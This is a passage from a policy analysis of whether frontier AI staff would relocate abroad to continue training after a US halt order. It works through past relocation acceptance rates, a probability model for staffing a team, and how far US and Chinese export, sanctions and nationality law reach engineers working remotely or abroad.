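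Other accounts gave smaller figures. Yicai Global's *Relocation of Microsoft’s Chinese AI Team Won’t Impact Related Operations in China* cited social media posts saying that about 100 people had received the email, which asked for an answer by 7 June and promised help with visas. Ma (2024) reported that Microsoft told China Daily only "a small number of employees" had the option. Nobody seems to have published how many accepted. Staff could refuse and keep their jobs, so a low number of acceptances would be weak evidence of how many people would move if their work at home had become illegal.

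Two American start-ups gave their engineers in China less choice. HeyGen, which makes AI avatars, began moving its engineers to Canada, and those who did not want the jobs there resigned, according to The Information's *American AI Startups Relocate China-Based Engineers*. Opus Clip, a video-editing company, was moving its engineers to Canada and Singapore. The article gives no numbers for either company. Manus took only some of its staff to Singapore, and it is not known how many it asked.

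| Move | Share who agreed | Why more might agree after a halt order | Why fewer might agree after a halt order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture Department, 2019 | 37% | AI staff earn more and may care more about their project | The staff stayed in their own country and their work was legal |
| Bureau of Land Management, 2019 | 23% | The bureau scattered colleagues across many offices | Same as above |
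| JetBrains, 2022 | A majority | The company could offer only jobs abroad, as after a halt | People had a war to get away from |
| Yandex and Nebius, 2022–24 | About 5% of all staff | Most could keep working at home | Those who joined Nebius had already left Russia |
| Microsoft in China, 2024 | Not published | Staff could refuse and keep their jobs | A large, stable employer arranged the visas |
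| HeyGen and Opus Clip | Not published | The moves took people away from the start-ups' main offices | No government had banned the work |

The government moves are probably the best guide to ordinary reluctance to relocate, because auditors counted the people affected. These moves may still overstate willingness after a halt order, since AI staff would have to emigrate and might break the law by continuing their work. The Russian cases show that many engineers will emigrate when life at home gets much worse, but a halt order alone would not have that effect on most AI researchers.

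### What scientists said and what they did

Surveys greatly overstate how willing people are to move. In March 2025, after the Trump administration had cut research funding, the journal Nature polled its American readers. Eos reports that 75.3% of about 1,600 respondents were considering leaving the country. Among the 1,030 postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who answered, 803 were considering it, according to Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad*.

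Nature recruited respondents through its website, newsletter and social media, so people who were angry about the cuts were probably more likely to answer. Rascius (2025) reported in *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'* that one of Nature's editors said the respondents were not a representative sample. The survey also asked whether respondents were "considering" leaving, and someone who had looked up salaries in Toronto once could honestly say yes.

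Applying for a job takes more effort than saying one would move. US scientists' applications for jobs abroad rose by 32% in early 2025, according to the Association of American Universities. The association does not report what share of scientists were applying before the increase.

Nobody has a precise count of how many scientists have since left, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Trump science funding cuts sending scientists abroad* (2026). The best figures are for new physics PhDs. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) uses an annual American Institute of Physics survey that asks graduates where they live the winter after their degree. The share of non-citizens living abroad rose from 16% to 29% in a year. Among US citizens, it rose from about 5% to almost 12% in two years.

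These are big changes, but 71% of the non-citizens and 88% of the citizens stayed. New graduates are also unusually free to move, since most have to look for a job anyway and few have children in school. Senior AI engineers would probably be less mobile.

Another study tracked 100 Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved elsewhere, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. The ten included some very influential people. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the magazine that she worried about the tacit knowledge that moves with them, such as knowing which research questions are most useful.

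Some researchers who intend to move abroad don't because there are too few places for them. Scientific American reports that the pilot of the EU's Choose Europe scheme will fund only hundreds of researchers from any country, fewer than the roughly 1,200 in the Nature poll who were considering a move. This limit would matter less for an AI project with money and chips, which could offer a job to everyone it wanted.

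Intentions still predict who is more likely to go. Mulvey cites a survey of young biomedical researchers in which the share likely to stay in the United States fell by 15.8% among citizens and 30.8% among non-citizens. In the physics figures, intentions to leave also rose more among non-citizens. More than half of leading AI researchers at US institutions started university abroad, so a developer might get more acceptances from its foreign staff, though some of them would rather go home than to a third country chosen by their employer.

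### What would make AI staff go or stay

Frontier developers can pay far more than a government agency. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and several left OpenAI to join. Others turned down similar sums. These people only had to change employer, usually within the same part of California, so the offers are weak evidence of what would persuade them to emigrate.

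Much of a researcher's pay is equity, usually shares or options earned over about four years, and those who leave early give up whatever they have not yet earned. If the whole company moved, this would be a reason to go with it. If the company stayed in the United States and some of its staff started again elsewhere, they would lose their unearned equity. The new project could offer its own shares, but investors might think these were worth little if American banks and funds refused to deal in them.

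Wealth has a mixed effect on willingness to move. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its staff shares that they can eventually sell, though employees usually have to wait up to six months after a listing. People with several million dollars can afford to move their families, but they can also afford to refuse, and may prefer to retire or wait for the order to end. They also have more to lose if the government freezes American assets or a court orders them to pay damages.

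Loyalty matters most in small groups. Most of Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and left at about the same time, so a respected leader can take a close team along. However, they stayed in the same city and profession. Moving abroad also affects a partner's career, a child's schooling and the care of an ageing parent, and loyalty to a leader does not remove those concerns. Several host states let spouses work, but a partner who is a lawyer or a doctor may need years to requalify.

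Staff's beliefs about AI could make them more or less willing to go. Some think powerful AI will cure diseases, or that somebody else will build it anyway, and they might see a halt as a mistake worth moving abroad to escape. But many at American developers also say that the United States should stay ahead of authoritarian states, and that belief gives them little reason to take the most advanced work out of the country against the government's wishes. Others would agree with the halt, especially if a serious accident had prompted it.

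Staff on H-1B visas have an extra reason to agree to move. If their US job ends, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. American colleagues who refuse to move can stay in the US and look for work without that deadline. The developer might keep those who refuse and give them other work, though, because a halt on frontier training would not stop it from selling its existing models.

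Legal risk would deter many people in either group, particularly those with families. Many would refuse simply because it was unclear how far American or Chinese law applied to them abroad.

### What two staff letters can show

The most striking example of AI staff acting together came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman unless the board resigned and brought him back. Most signed within a day, and Altman returned as chief executive within the week.

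The letter shows that almost an entire AI company can agree very quickly to leave together, and that staff will follow a leader they trust, but it does not show that 90% of them would emigrate. Microsoft had said it would hire them all and was ready to match their pay. Nobody would have needed a visa or a new school for their children. Staff also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

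The letter was also only a threat to leave, and the board gave way before anyone had to act on it. Some employees later told reporters that they had not wanted to work at Microsoft. Others may have signed because everyone around them had. A similar letter about moving to Zurich would be stronger evidence if the signatories had already taken steps to move, such as ending their leases.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is more relevant to whether staff would agree with a halt. Employees who publicly support slower development would presumably be less willing to go abroad to keep working at the old pace, so a project that depended on several of them could lose them.

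A letter like this cannot show how common the view is. People who did not sign may disagree, fear for their jobs, or never have seen it. Signing is also easier than giving up a career. Someone can want every developer to slow down together and still object to an order that binds only American companies. People who signed either letter were not asked whether they would move to another country.

### What an employer can require

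A US employer can usually make relocation a condition of the job. Most American employees work "at will", so either side can end the job at any time unless a contract or law says otherwise. The employer can dismiss people who refuse to move, as the Agriculture Department threatened to do, but it can't make them go, because courts do not order people to perform personal services.

Several rules make the choice less one-sided:

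- Notice. Federal law requires many employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. California applies a similar rule when a covered employer moves substantially all of its operations at a site 100 miles or more away.
- Honesty. California also lets workers claim double damages from an employer that knowingly uses false statements about the job to persuade them to move.
- Illegal work. In California, an employer that dismisses someone for refusing to break the law can face a claim for wrongful dismissal. If the halt order covered the work abroad, staff who refused to do it would have this protection.
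- Leaving. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and since 2026 it has restricted contracts that make workers repay money if they leave early. A developer there could not easily tie its staff to a foreign project in advance.

Contracts matter more elsewhere. A British employer may have a contract clause that lets it change an employee's place of work, but it must use the clause reasonably, and a sudden transfer to another continent would probably be unreasonable. In China, moving someone's workplace generally requires their agreement. If circumstances change so much that the contract can no longer be carried out, and the two sides can't agree on new terms, the employer can dismiss the employee with notice and severance.

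Chinese law sets normal severance at a month's pay for each year worked, often written as N. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Manus offered between N+3 and 2N to the staff it left behind. Generous severance may mean that fewer former staff both hold a grievance and know the details of the move.

### The chance of filling every role

A developer can lose half of its staff and still operate if the right people agree to move. For a core team, the important number is the chance that at least one person in every role agrees.

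Suppose there are *k* necessary roles, *r* people who could fill each one, and a probability *p* that any given person agrees, with everyone deciding independently. A role stays empty only if all *r* people refuse, which has probability (1−*p*)^*r*. The role is therefore covered with probability 1−(1−*p*)^*r*, and all the roles are covered with probability:

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*)^*k*

The table uses 20 roles, close to the 18 in the earlier example of a 50-person team. The 37% column uses the Agriculture Department's acceptance rate, and 25% is slightly above the Bureau of Land Management's rate.

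| People able to fill each role | 25% agree | 37% agree | 50% agree | 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 0.3% | 7% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 12% | 53% | 99% |
| 10 | 31% | 82% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

With three candidates for each role, 60 people in all, the project would almost certainly fail at the acceptance rates seen in the government moves. Even if half of the candidates agreed, it would have only a 7% chance of filling every role. If 80% agreed, the chance would be 85%, but nothing in the record suggests that 80% of a group would emigrate in defiance of their government.

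A developer could improve its chances by asking more people. For a 90% chance of covering all 20 roles, it would need 19 candidates per role if 25% agreed, 12 if 37% did, eight if 50% did and four if 80% did. At 37%, that means asking 240 people, slightly fewer than the roughly 260 on the author list for OpenAI's o1. Only the biggest developers have that many people who understand frontier training, and even they would have too few in the rarest specialisms.

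Visas reduce the odds further, because each role needs someone who agrees to go and can start on time. If half agree and 80% of them get their permits on time, each candidate has a 40% chance of being available. With three candidates per role, the chance of filling all 20 roles on time falls from 7% to under 1%. Staff refusing to go can end a project that late permits would only delay.

The formula treats every role as equally necessary and every candidate as able to do only one job. A real team has people who can cover for each other, which raises the odds, but it also needs more than one person in some roles, such as monitoring the training run around the clock, which lowers them.

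### When people decide together

People's decisions would depend on one another. They would ask who else was going, and many would wait to see what their team leader did. The table keeps 20 roles with three candidates each, but changes how the candidates decide.

| How people decide | 25% agree | 50% agree | 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 0.002% | 7% | 85% |
| The whole group together | 25% | 50% | 80% |
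| The three candidates for each role together, but each role separately | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 1% |

If everyone makes the same choice, the project covers every role or none, so its chance of success is the chance that the group agrees to go. Compared with separate decisions, this greatly improves the project's chances when few people are inclined to go and slightly lowers them when most are. The OpenAI letter looks like this sort of group decision.

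The last row is the worst for the project. If the three people who know the reinforcement-learning tasks all follow a manager who refuses, having three is no better than having one. Close-knit specialist teams could easily behave this way, so a developer that wanted backups would put them in different teams.

Real groups would probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a respected leader persuades people and 80% agree, and a 50% chance that the leader fails and only 20% do. On average, 50% still agree, but the chance of covering all 20 roles rises from 7% to about 43%. Nearly all of that 43% comes from the case where the leader succeeds.

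A public pledge can help people coordinate, because each new name makes the next person more confident. Employees planning to defy a halt order would find a pledge harder to organize, because a list of names would be useful evidence for prosecutors, and a secret list would not reassure people who couldn't see it. An open letter written before any order existed would be safer to sign, but signers could more easily go back on it.

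If a US developer made an open offer to its research staff after a halt order, a reasonable guess is that 10% to 35% would accept. The upper end is about the Kansas City rate, and the lower end allows for emigration and legal risk. Half or more of a small group that had worked together for years might go if its leader went first. Both guesses could be badly wrong, because nobody has tested them on people this wealthy or this attached to their work.

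### Hiring in the host state

The project could also hire people who already live in the host state, leaving fewer roles for movers to fill. With three candidates per role and half of them agreeing to move, the chance of covering every role rises from 7% with 20 roles to 26% with ten and 51% with five. If only a quarter agree, the chance is still about 6% with five roles, so local hiring would not be enough if few staff were willing to move.

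Some roles are easier to fill locally than others. Data centres in many countries employ people who can keep a cluster running, and good distributed-systems engineers work in London, Zurich, Paris and Toronto. Google DeepMind's London staff include researchers with frontier experience, although they would have to leave jobs that the halt order might not affect. Reinforcement-learning specialists who have built tasks for a leading model would be much harder to find.

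A developer with a research office abroad has an advantage. Its staff in Zurich or London could join without moving, and some already know the company's methods. They might still refuse for the same reasons as their American colleagues, especially if they depended on the US parent for their shares.

New recruits also need time to learn. In Kansas City the agencies took about two years to replace most of what they had lost, though they were limited to government pay and had too few managers to do the hiring. An AI project could pay more and hire faster. But its first few experienced arrivals would have to choose and train the recruits while rebuilding the software, so a project with only five or ten movers might have enough staff long before it was ready to start a run.

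## Does domestic law still reach staff who work remotely or from abroad?

American law can bind a US citizen anywhere in the world, but courts assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Some export and sanctions rules already apply to Americans abroad, but none of them generally forbids an American to train a frontier model for a company in a friendly country. The reach of a halt order would therefore depend on its wording and on what the government could do to someone who had already left.

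### Four grounds for binding a person

A government can claim authority over an engineer on four main grounds:

- Presence. The engineer is in the country, or does part of the work there.
- Nationality. The engineer is a citizen, wherever he or she lives. Many US rules treat permanent residents the same way.
- Control of the technology. The engineer uses chips, software or technical information that the state's export rules cover, even in a third country.
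- Control of the employer. The engineer works for a company organised in the state, or for a foreign company that it owns.

A country can most easily enforce its law against people on its territory, because police can search a house and arrest the person in it. It can also reach staff through their employer, but this leaves gaps. Under US export rules, a company incorporated in the United States is a US person, and so are its branches abroad, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*. A separately incorporated subsidiary in London or Zurich generally is not, though Americans who work there are.

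Washington can still give orders to the American parent, but a host state's courts may block them. In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, to stop its French subsidiary from completing an order bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and judges in Paris appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary for three months so that it could deliver. A host government that wanted an AI project could try something similar. But an AI subsidiary needs a constant supply of chips and money from its parent, so a court would find it much harder to keep one running than to keep a factory open to finish a single order.

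### Citizens abroad and the presumption against extraterritorial reach

The leading case on citizens abroad is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an oil executive, had moved to Paris in 1924. Prosecutors wanted him as a witness in a criminal trial arising from the Teapot Dome bribery scandal, and an American consul served him with two subpoenas in France. He ignored both, so the trial court fined him $30,000 for each and took the money from his property in the United States.

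The justices upheld the fines. Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, so its laws bound him in France if Congress had made them apply abroad. They added that the United States can require a citizen to come home when the public interest demands it and punish a refusal, and that Congress decides when to use this power. They also found that serving the subpoena had not violated any right of France.

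The same opinion contains the main limit, which is that courts read an act of Congress as applying only inside the United States unless a contrary intention appears. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court applied this presumption strictly, holding that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does. Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), judges first look for that clear indication. If they find none, they ask what conduct the statute is mainly concerned with and whether that conduct took place in the United States.

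*United States v. Bowman* (1922) made an exception for crimes against the government itself, such as defrauding a state-owned company, which people can commit as easily abroad as at home. Prosecutors might argue that defying a national-security halt is such a crime. That would be hard to argue about an American building a commercial product for a Swiss firm.

Congress can make a law apply abroad by saying so in the statute. The law against supporting foreign terrorist organisations, for example, covers US nationals and permanent residents who act abroad. It also covers other foreigners whom the authorities later bring to the United States or find there.

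### Export rules on what Americans do abroad

Several existing rules regulate a person's work as well as the goods they ship. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars US persons from supporting certain work without a licence. This covers certain foreign programmes for nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, as well as military-intelligence work in China, Russia, four other named countries and some embargoed ones. Support includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help such work.

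The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* applies this rule to US persons "wherever located". An American engineer living in Singapore would break it by training a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, but not by training a chatbot for a Singaporean bank. The statute behind the rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows such controls only on activities that concern weapons of mass destruction or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Civilian AI is not on that list, so the Commerce Department would have to connect a general ban on AI training to one of the listed activities.

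In October 2022 the US Commerce Department informed US persons that helping China's most advanced chip factories could amount to supporting weapons programmes, and that they now needed a licence to do so. The restriction took effect five days later. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese memory maker YMTC had asked American staff in core jobs to leave. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop development work, and the Dutch company ASML told its US staff to stop serving customers in China. American suppliers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior jobs at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

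A rule aimed at people changed behaviour within days, and there seems to be no public record of anyone being prosecuted for breaking it. Employers did much of the enforcing. ASML had its own business in the United States to protect, and individuals with a house or family there had similar reasons for caution. Some people gave up their American citizenship instead. In April 2025 the annual report of AMEC, another Chinese equipment maker, listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as a Chinese citizen after years as an American. YMTC kept making chips, but it lost American equipment and support at the same time as its staff, so outsiders cannot tell how much the loss of staff hurt it.

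The government has since narrowed the rule to people who authorise or deliver shipments or who service equipment, so it no longer covers clerical work. It also exempts Americans employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. In an example in the eCFR, a freelancer can do a job for an allied company without a licence but needs one to do the same job for a company based elsewhere. A halt order that copied this exemption would leave open most of the countries where a relocated team would probably go.

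### Help with nuclear technology

The closest existing model for a ban on taking know-how abroad is Part 810, a set of Energy Department rules on nuclear technology. Anyone under US jurisdiction needs authorisation to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium in another country, even by giving advice. The rules give general permission for much of this work in a list of friendly countries and do not cover public information.

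US prosecutors have enforced rules against unauthorised technical help to foreign nuclear companies. Allen Ho, a naturalised American engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company design and make reactor parts. He had no authorisation and pleaded guilty in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. Ho's offence resembles what the organiser of a relocated AI team would do, since his main contribution was finding people who knew how to do the work.

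Military know-how has similar protection. Three former US intelligence and military employees joined a company in the United Arab Emirates and helped it hack computers and phones for the government there. US law still applied to them while they lived abroad, and in 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution on charges that included supplying a "defense service" without a licence.

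### Emergency powers and the Griffith case

Woodruff expects a president to use an emergency-powers law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It covers only transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

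Virgil Griffith, an American who worked on the Ethereum cryptocurrency, was living in Singapore when he spoke at a blockchain conference in North Korea in April 2019. The State Department had refused him permission to go. Prosecutors accused him of explaining how the country could use cryptocurrency to avoid sanctions, while his lawyers argued that he had only repeated public information. FBI agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport that November. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison, which a court later shortened.

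Griffith had supplied only a talk and some conversations, which US sanctions treated as services. But the case depended on a near-total embargo of North Korea, and no such embargo exists for Switzerland or Canada. The government also had him in custody because he flew home. Prosecutors charged two alleged partners, a Briton and a Spaniard. Saudi Arabia held the Briton for months, then released him. Spanish police arrested the Spaniard in 2023, but a judge released him. Neither man seems to have stood trial in the United States.

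Sanctions also limit what Americans can do for foreign colleagues. Under the Iran rules, a US person may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreigner's transaction that would be illegal for an American. An American manager in London therefore cannot pass an Iranian contract to a British deputy, and many international firms exclude their American staff from such decisions. A halt order with a facilitation clause would bar an American from writing code for a foreign project, approving its budget or recruiting for it.

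IEEPA covers threats from abroad, so it is a poor basis for ordering American laboratories to stop training. It fits work for a foreign project better. Congress has excluded personal communications and "informational materials" such as publications from the act, and an engineer might argue that a training recipe is informational material. After a court ruled against President Trump's use of the act for tariffs, Redwood Research's essay on relocation argued that an outright ban differs from a tax. That argument is reasonable but has not been tested for a halt order.

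Staff might also object that explaining a method is free speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful training and expert advice for designated terrorist groups, but it relied heavily on the danger those groups posed. A court would be less willing to extend that reasoning to advice for a Canadian start-up, unless the halt followed a serious accident.

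### Are model weights and training know-how controlled?

Under the US deemed-export rule, an employee who tells a foreign national about a controlled technique in a California office is treated as exporting it to that person's country. The rule does not cover conversations with permanent residents or refugees, and it applies only to technology that US export rules control for that country.

Export rules no longer have a separate category for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one for the most heavily trained closed models, but the government never enforced it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, formally withdrew it through the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms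 that the category, numbered 4E091, is gone. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a linked rule that could have covered some weights produced abroad is gone too.

The reader of Woodruff's essay who doubted that export rules cover weights was therefore largely right. Unpublished weights made in the United States probably still count as ordinary technology or software, which needs an export licence for embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and weapons work, but not for most friendly countries. The government can quickly change the rules for one company, as it did in June 2026 when it sent a letter restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5.

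Knowledge of how to train a model is even less restricted. Export rules control much of the technology for making advanced chips, but they have no category for choosing a learning rate, diagnosing a loss spike or designing reinforcement-learning tasks. They also don't cover anything already published. An American who moved to Zurich and trained a frontier model there from memory, for a Swiss company with no forbidden customers, would apparently break no current export rule.

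The engineer could still face a claim from the old employer. Federal trade-secrets law applies abroad if the person is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if any act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Motorola recover damages under this law for sales that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had made outside the United States. Hytera had hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia who brought thousands of documents with them. A claim against someone who took no files would be much weaker.

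### Running a cluster from another country

Engineers can start jobs and read the results over the internet, while technicians at the data center replace failed parts. A lab can therefore move a training run without moving most of its staff.

Chinese developers already work this way. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their luggage, holding about 4.8 petabytes of training data that would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, slightly more than Arcee used for Trinity Large. The engineers planned to train a model there and take home its weights, a few hundred gigabytes. Later that year, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were also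 training models in South-East Asia.

American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips but did not clearly stop them from renting time on those chips. The Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service, so providing it was not an export. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of the chips as demand from Chinese customers moved there.

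A bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled items and impose penalties, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* (2026) reported that the bill had not passed the Senate by 17 November. Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress takes office in January.

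Commerce acted without it. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 15,800 units each, so the Malaysian job would have been well over the limit.

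The requirement also covers data-centre operators that already have the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation to switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. If a foreign data centre cannot show who its customers are, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. The firm doubts whether Congress has given Commerce all of this power, since Commerce's own bureau had lobbied for the bill. The bureau also claims that its 2023 rules already barred much of this trade. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has told customers it will not sell to those who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

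The new rule does not affect an American team that moves to a Swiss company. But it could serve as a model, because it lets Washington control foreign engineers through their chips, without authority over the engineers. A halt order could require the same licence for data centres that serve the relocated project. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion.

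It also makes some destinations harder. Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A team that left its American parent and incorporated in Singapore would lose that exemption. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

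None of these measures covers an engineer in California who logs in to a cluster in Switzerland. They all concern foreign access to American chips, whereas this engineer is using a foreign cluster from the United States. The government would have to rely on the engineer's presence in the country, which is its strongest basis for jurisdiction anyway.

### China's rules on exporting technology

China regulates the transfer of technology out of the country, whether by sale, investment or cooperation. The rules cover know-how and technical services as well as patents. Officials keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added algorithms that recommend personalised content.

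On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters, with comments due by 15 November. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the restrictions would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Licensing the technology abroad or running it on foreign servers could need approval, though open-source releases would get automatic licences under the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

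If the ministries adopt the draft as described, a Chinese company might need a licence to send its training code and weights to a rented cluster in Malaysia. That would restrict the remote training that American chip rules encouraged. The draft is less clear about an engineer who emigrates taking only what they remember, because the existing rules cover transfers out of China, and an engineer already living in Singapore may not be making one.

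Other Chinese rules apply to people even when they are abroad. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers Chinese citizens who supply controlled items to foreigners, and China claims authority over people abroad who break it. In October 2025 the commerce ministry barred Chinese citizens from giving substantial help to rare-earth mining or magnet production abroad without permission, but in November it suspended the measure for a year. The measure resembles the American rule on chip factories, and China could write a similar one for AI.

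Chinese criminal law also applies to citizens who commit crimes abroad, although the authorities may overlook minor ones. China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who settles abroad and becomes a Canadian citizen automatically loses Chinese citizenship, whereas an American who becomes a Canadian citizen normally keeps US citizenship. Chinese officials can also ban an engineer from leaving the country for breaching technology-export rules. The National Law Review contrasts this with US export rules, which regulate the transfer of technology and not the movement of people as such.

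### A halt order applied to four people

Suppose a US halt order takes one of three forms:

- By place: "No one may train a frontier model in the United States."
- By person: "No US person, wherever located, may train a frontier model or knowingly support its training."
- By technology: "No one may use US-controlled chips, software or technical information, anywhere, to train a frontier model without a licence."

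Assuming Congress has authorised each form, the table shows how it would apply to four people who work on the same run at a data centre in Switzerland.

| Person | By place | By person | By technology | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen who logs in from home in California | Disputed | Bound | Bound | Evidence of the work, then a judge |
| Citizen who has emigrated to Zurich | Not bound | Bound | Bound | US assets, a trip home, or extradition |
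| Permanent resident who has moved to Toronto | Not bound | Bound until the status ends | Bound | The same, with less to threaten |
| French former employee in Paris | Not bound | Not bound | Bound | Pressure on suppliers and banks |

If the law bans training in the United States and a citizen works from home in California on a run abroad, defence lawyers would argue that training happens where the chips are. Prosecutors would answer that the engineer chose the settings and issued the commands in California. A drafter could settle the matter by also banning anyone in the United States from operating, directing or advising a run abroad. Enforcement would be fairly easy once the authorities had a name, since a judge could order a search or issue an injunction within days. Finding the name might be harder, because an internet provider's records would show an encrypted connection to a foreign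 address, which is common. Investigators would probably start with payments or information from a colleague.

An engineer who has emigrated but is still a US citizen is in Blackmer's position, so Congress can bind them, but only with a law that clearly applies abroad. The government could fine them and collect from their property in the US, including shares held through a US broker, which for some staff would be most of their wealth. Bringing them back would be harder, because extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and Switzerland has no ban on training models. Swiss law also generally rules out extradition for breaches of trade or economic-policy rules.

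Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, but prosecutors can sometimes meet that requirement by charging a different offence. When the United States sought Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, from Canada, the underlying dispute was over sanctions on Iran that Canada had lifted. A Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the case could proceed because American prosecutors had charged her with fraud, which is a crime in both countries. She spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver before a settlement let her go home. An engineer who had lied to a bank or a chip supplier about the project could be charged with fraud in the same way. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have no extradition treaty with the United States, but the engineer would still have to avoid travelling to countries that do.

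The engineer could also renounce US citizenship, which requires an appointment with a US consular officer abroad and can leave wealthy people with a large tax bill. Renouncing would end the duty under the wording by person, but not liability for earlier acts.

US export rules already count green-card holders as US persons wherever they live, so a halt order could do the same. An engineer with a green card who moves to Toronto for good puts that status at risk, but generally remains a permanent resident in law until they formally give it up or an immigration judge ends it. The engineer could escape the order by filing a form to surrender the card. The government's most obvious punishment, taking the card away, would also release them from the order. *Blackmer* is weaker authority for permanent residents, because it rested on the allegiance of citizens. A court might accept the rule for someone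 who still claimed the right to return but be more doubtful about someone who had plainly left for good.

*The French former employee.* The United States has no authority based on nationality or location over a French citizen in Paris who once worked in San Francisco on an H-1B visa. It would have authority based on technology if the project used chips that US rules cover. Most advanced AI chips qualify even when they are made in Taiwan, because the rules extend to foreign products made with American technology, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept this worldwide scope. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can also issue an order against an individual foreign person, for example to deny them access to US-controlled goods. France does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, so a prosecution would have to wait until the person traveled to another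 country.

Conspiracy charges would not necessarily reach staff whom a law does not cover directly. Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive, worked outside the United States for the French company Alstom. In 2018 a US federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors could not use conspiracy to charge him under a foreign-bribery law if he did not belong to one of the groups that law covers. If a halt order covered only US persons, lawyers for a French engineer charged with conspiracy would cite that decision.

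The government could instead put financial sanctions on the engineer, which require no arrest. After the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, in August 2025, he described losing accounts with American companies and much of his access to ordinary banking, although he lives in Europe. The project's other foreign staff would see the effects of such sanctions. Foreign employers also depend on dollars. In 2017 CSE Global, a Singaporean engineering group, paid the United States about $12 million because dollar payments for its Iranian work had passed through American banks.

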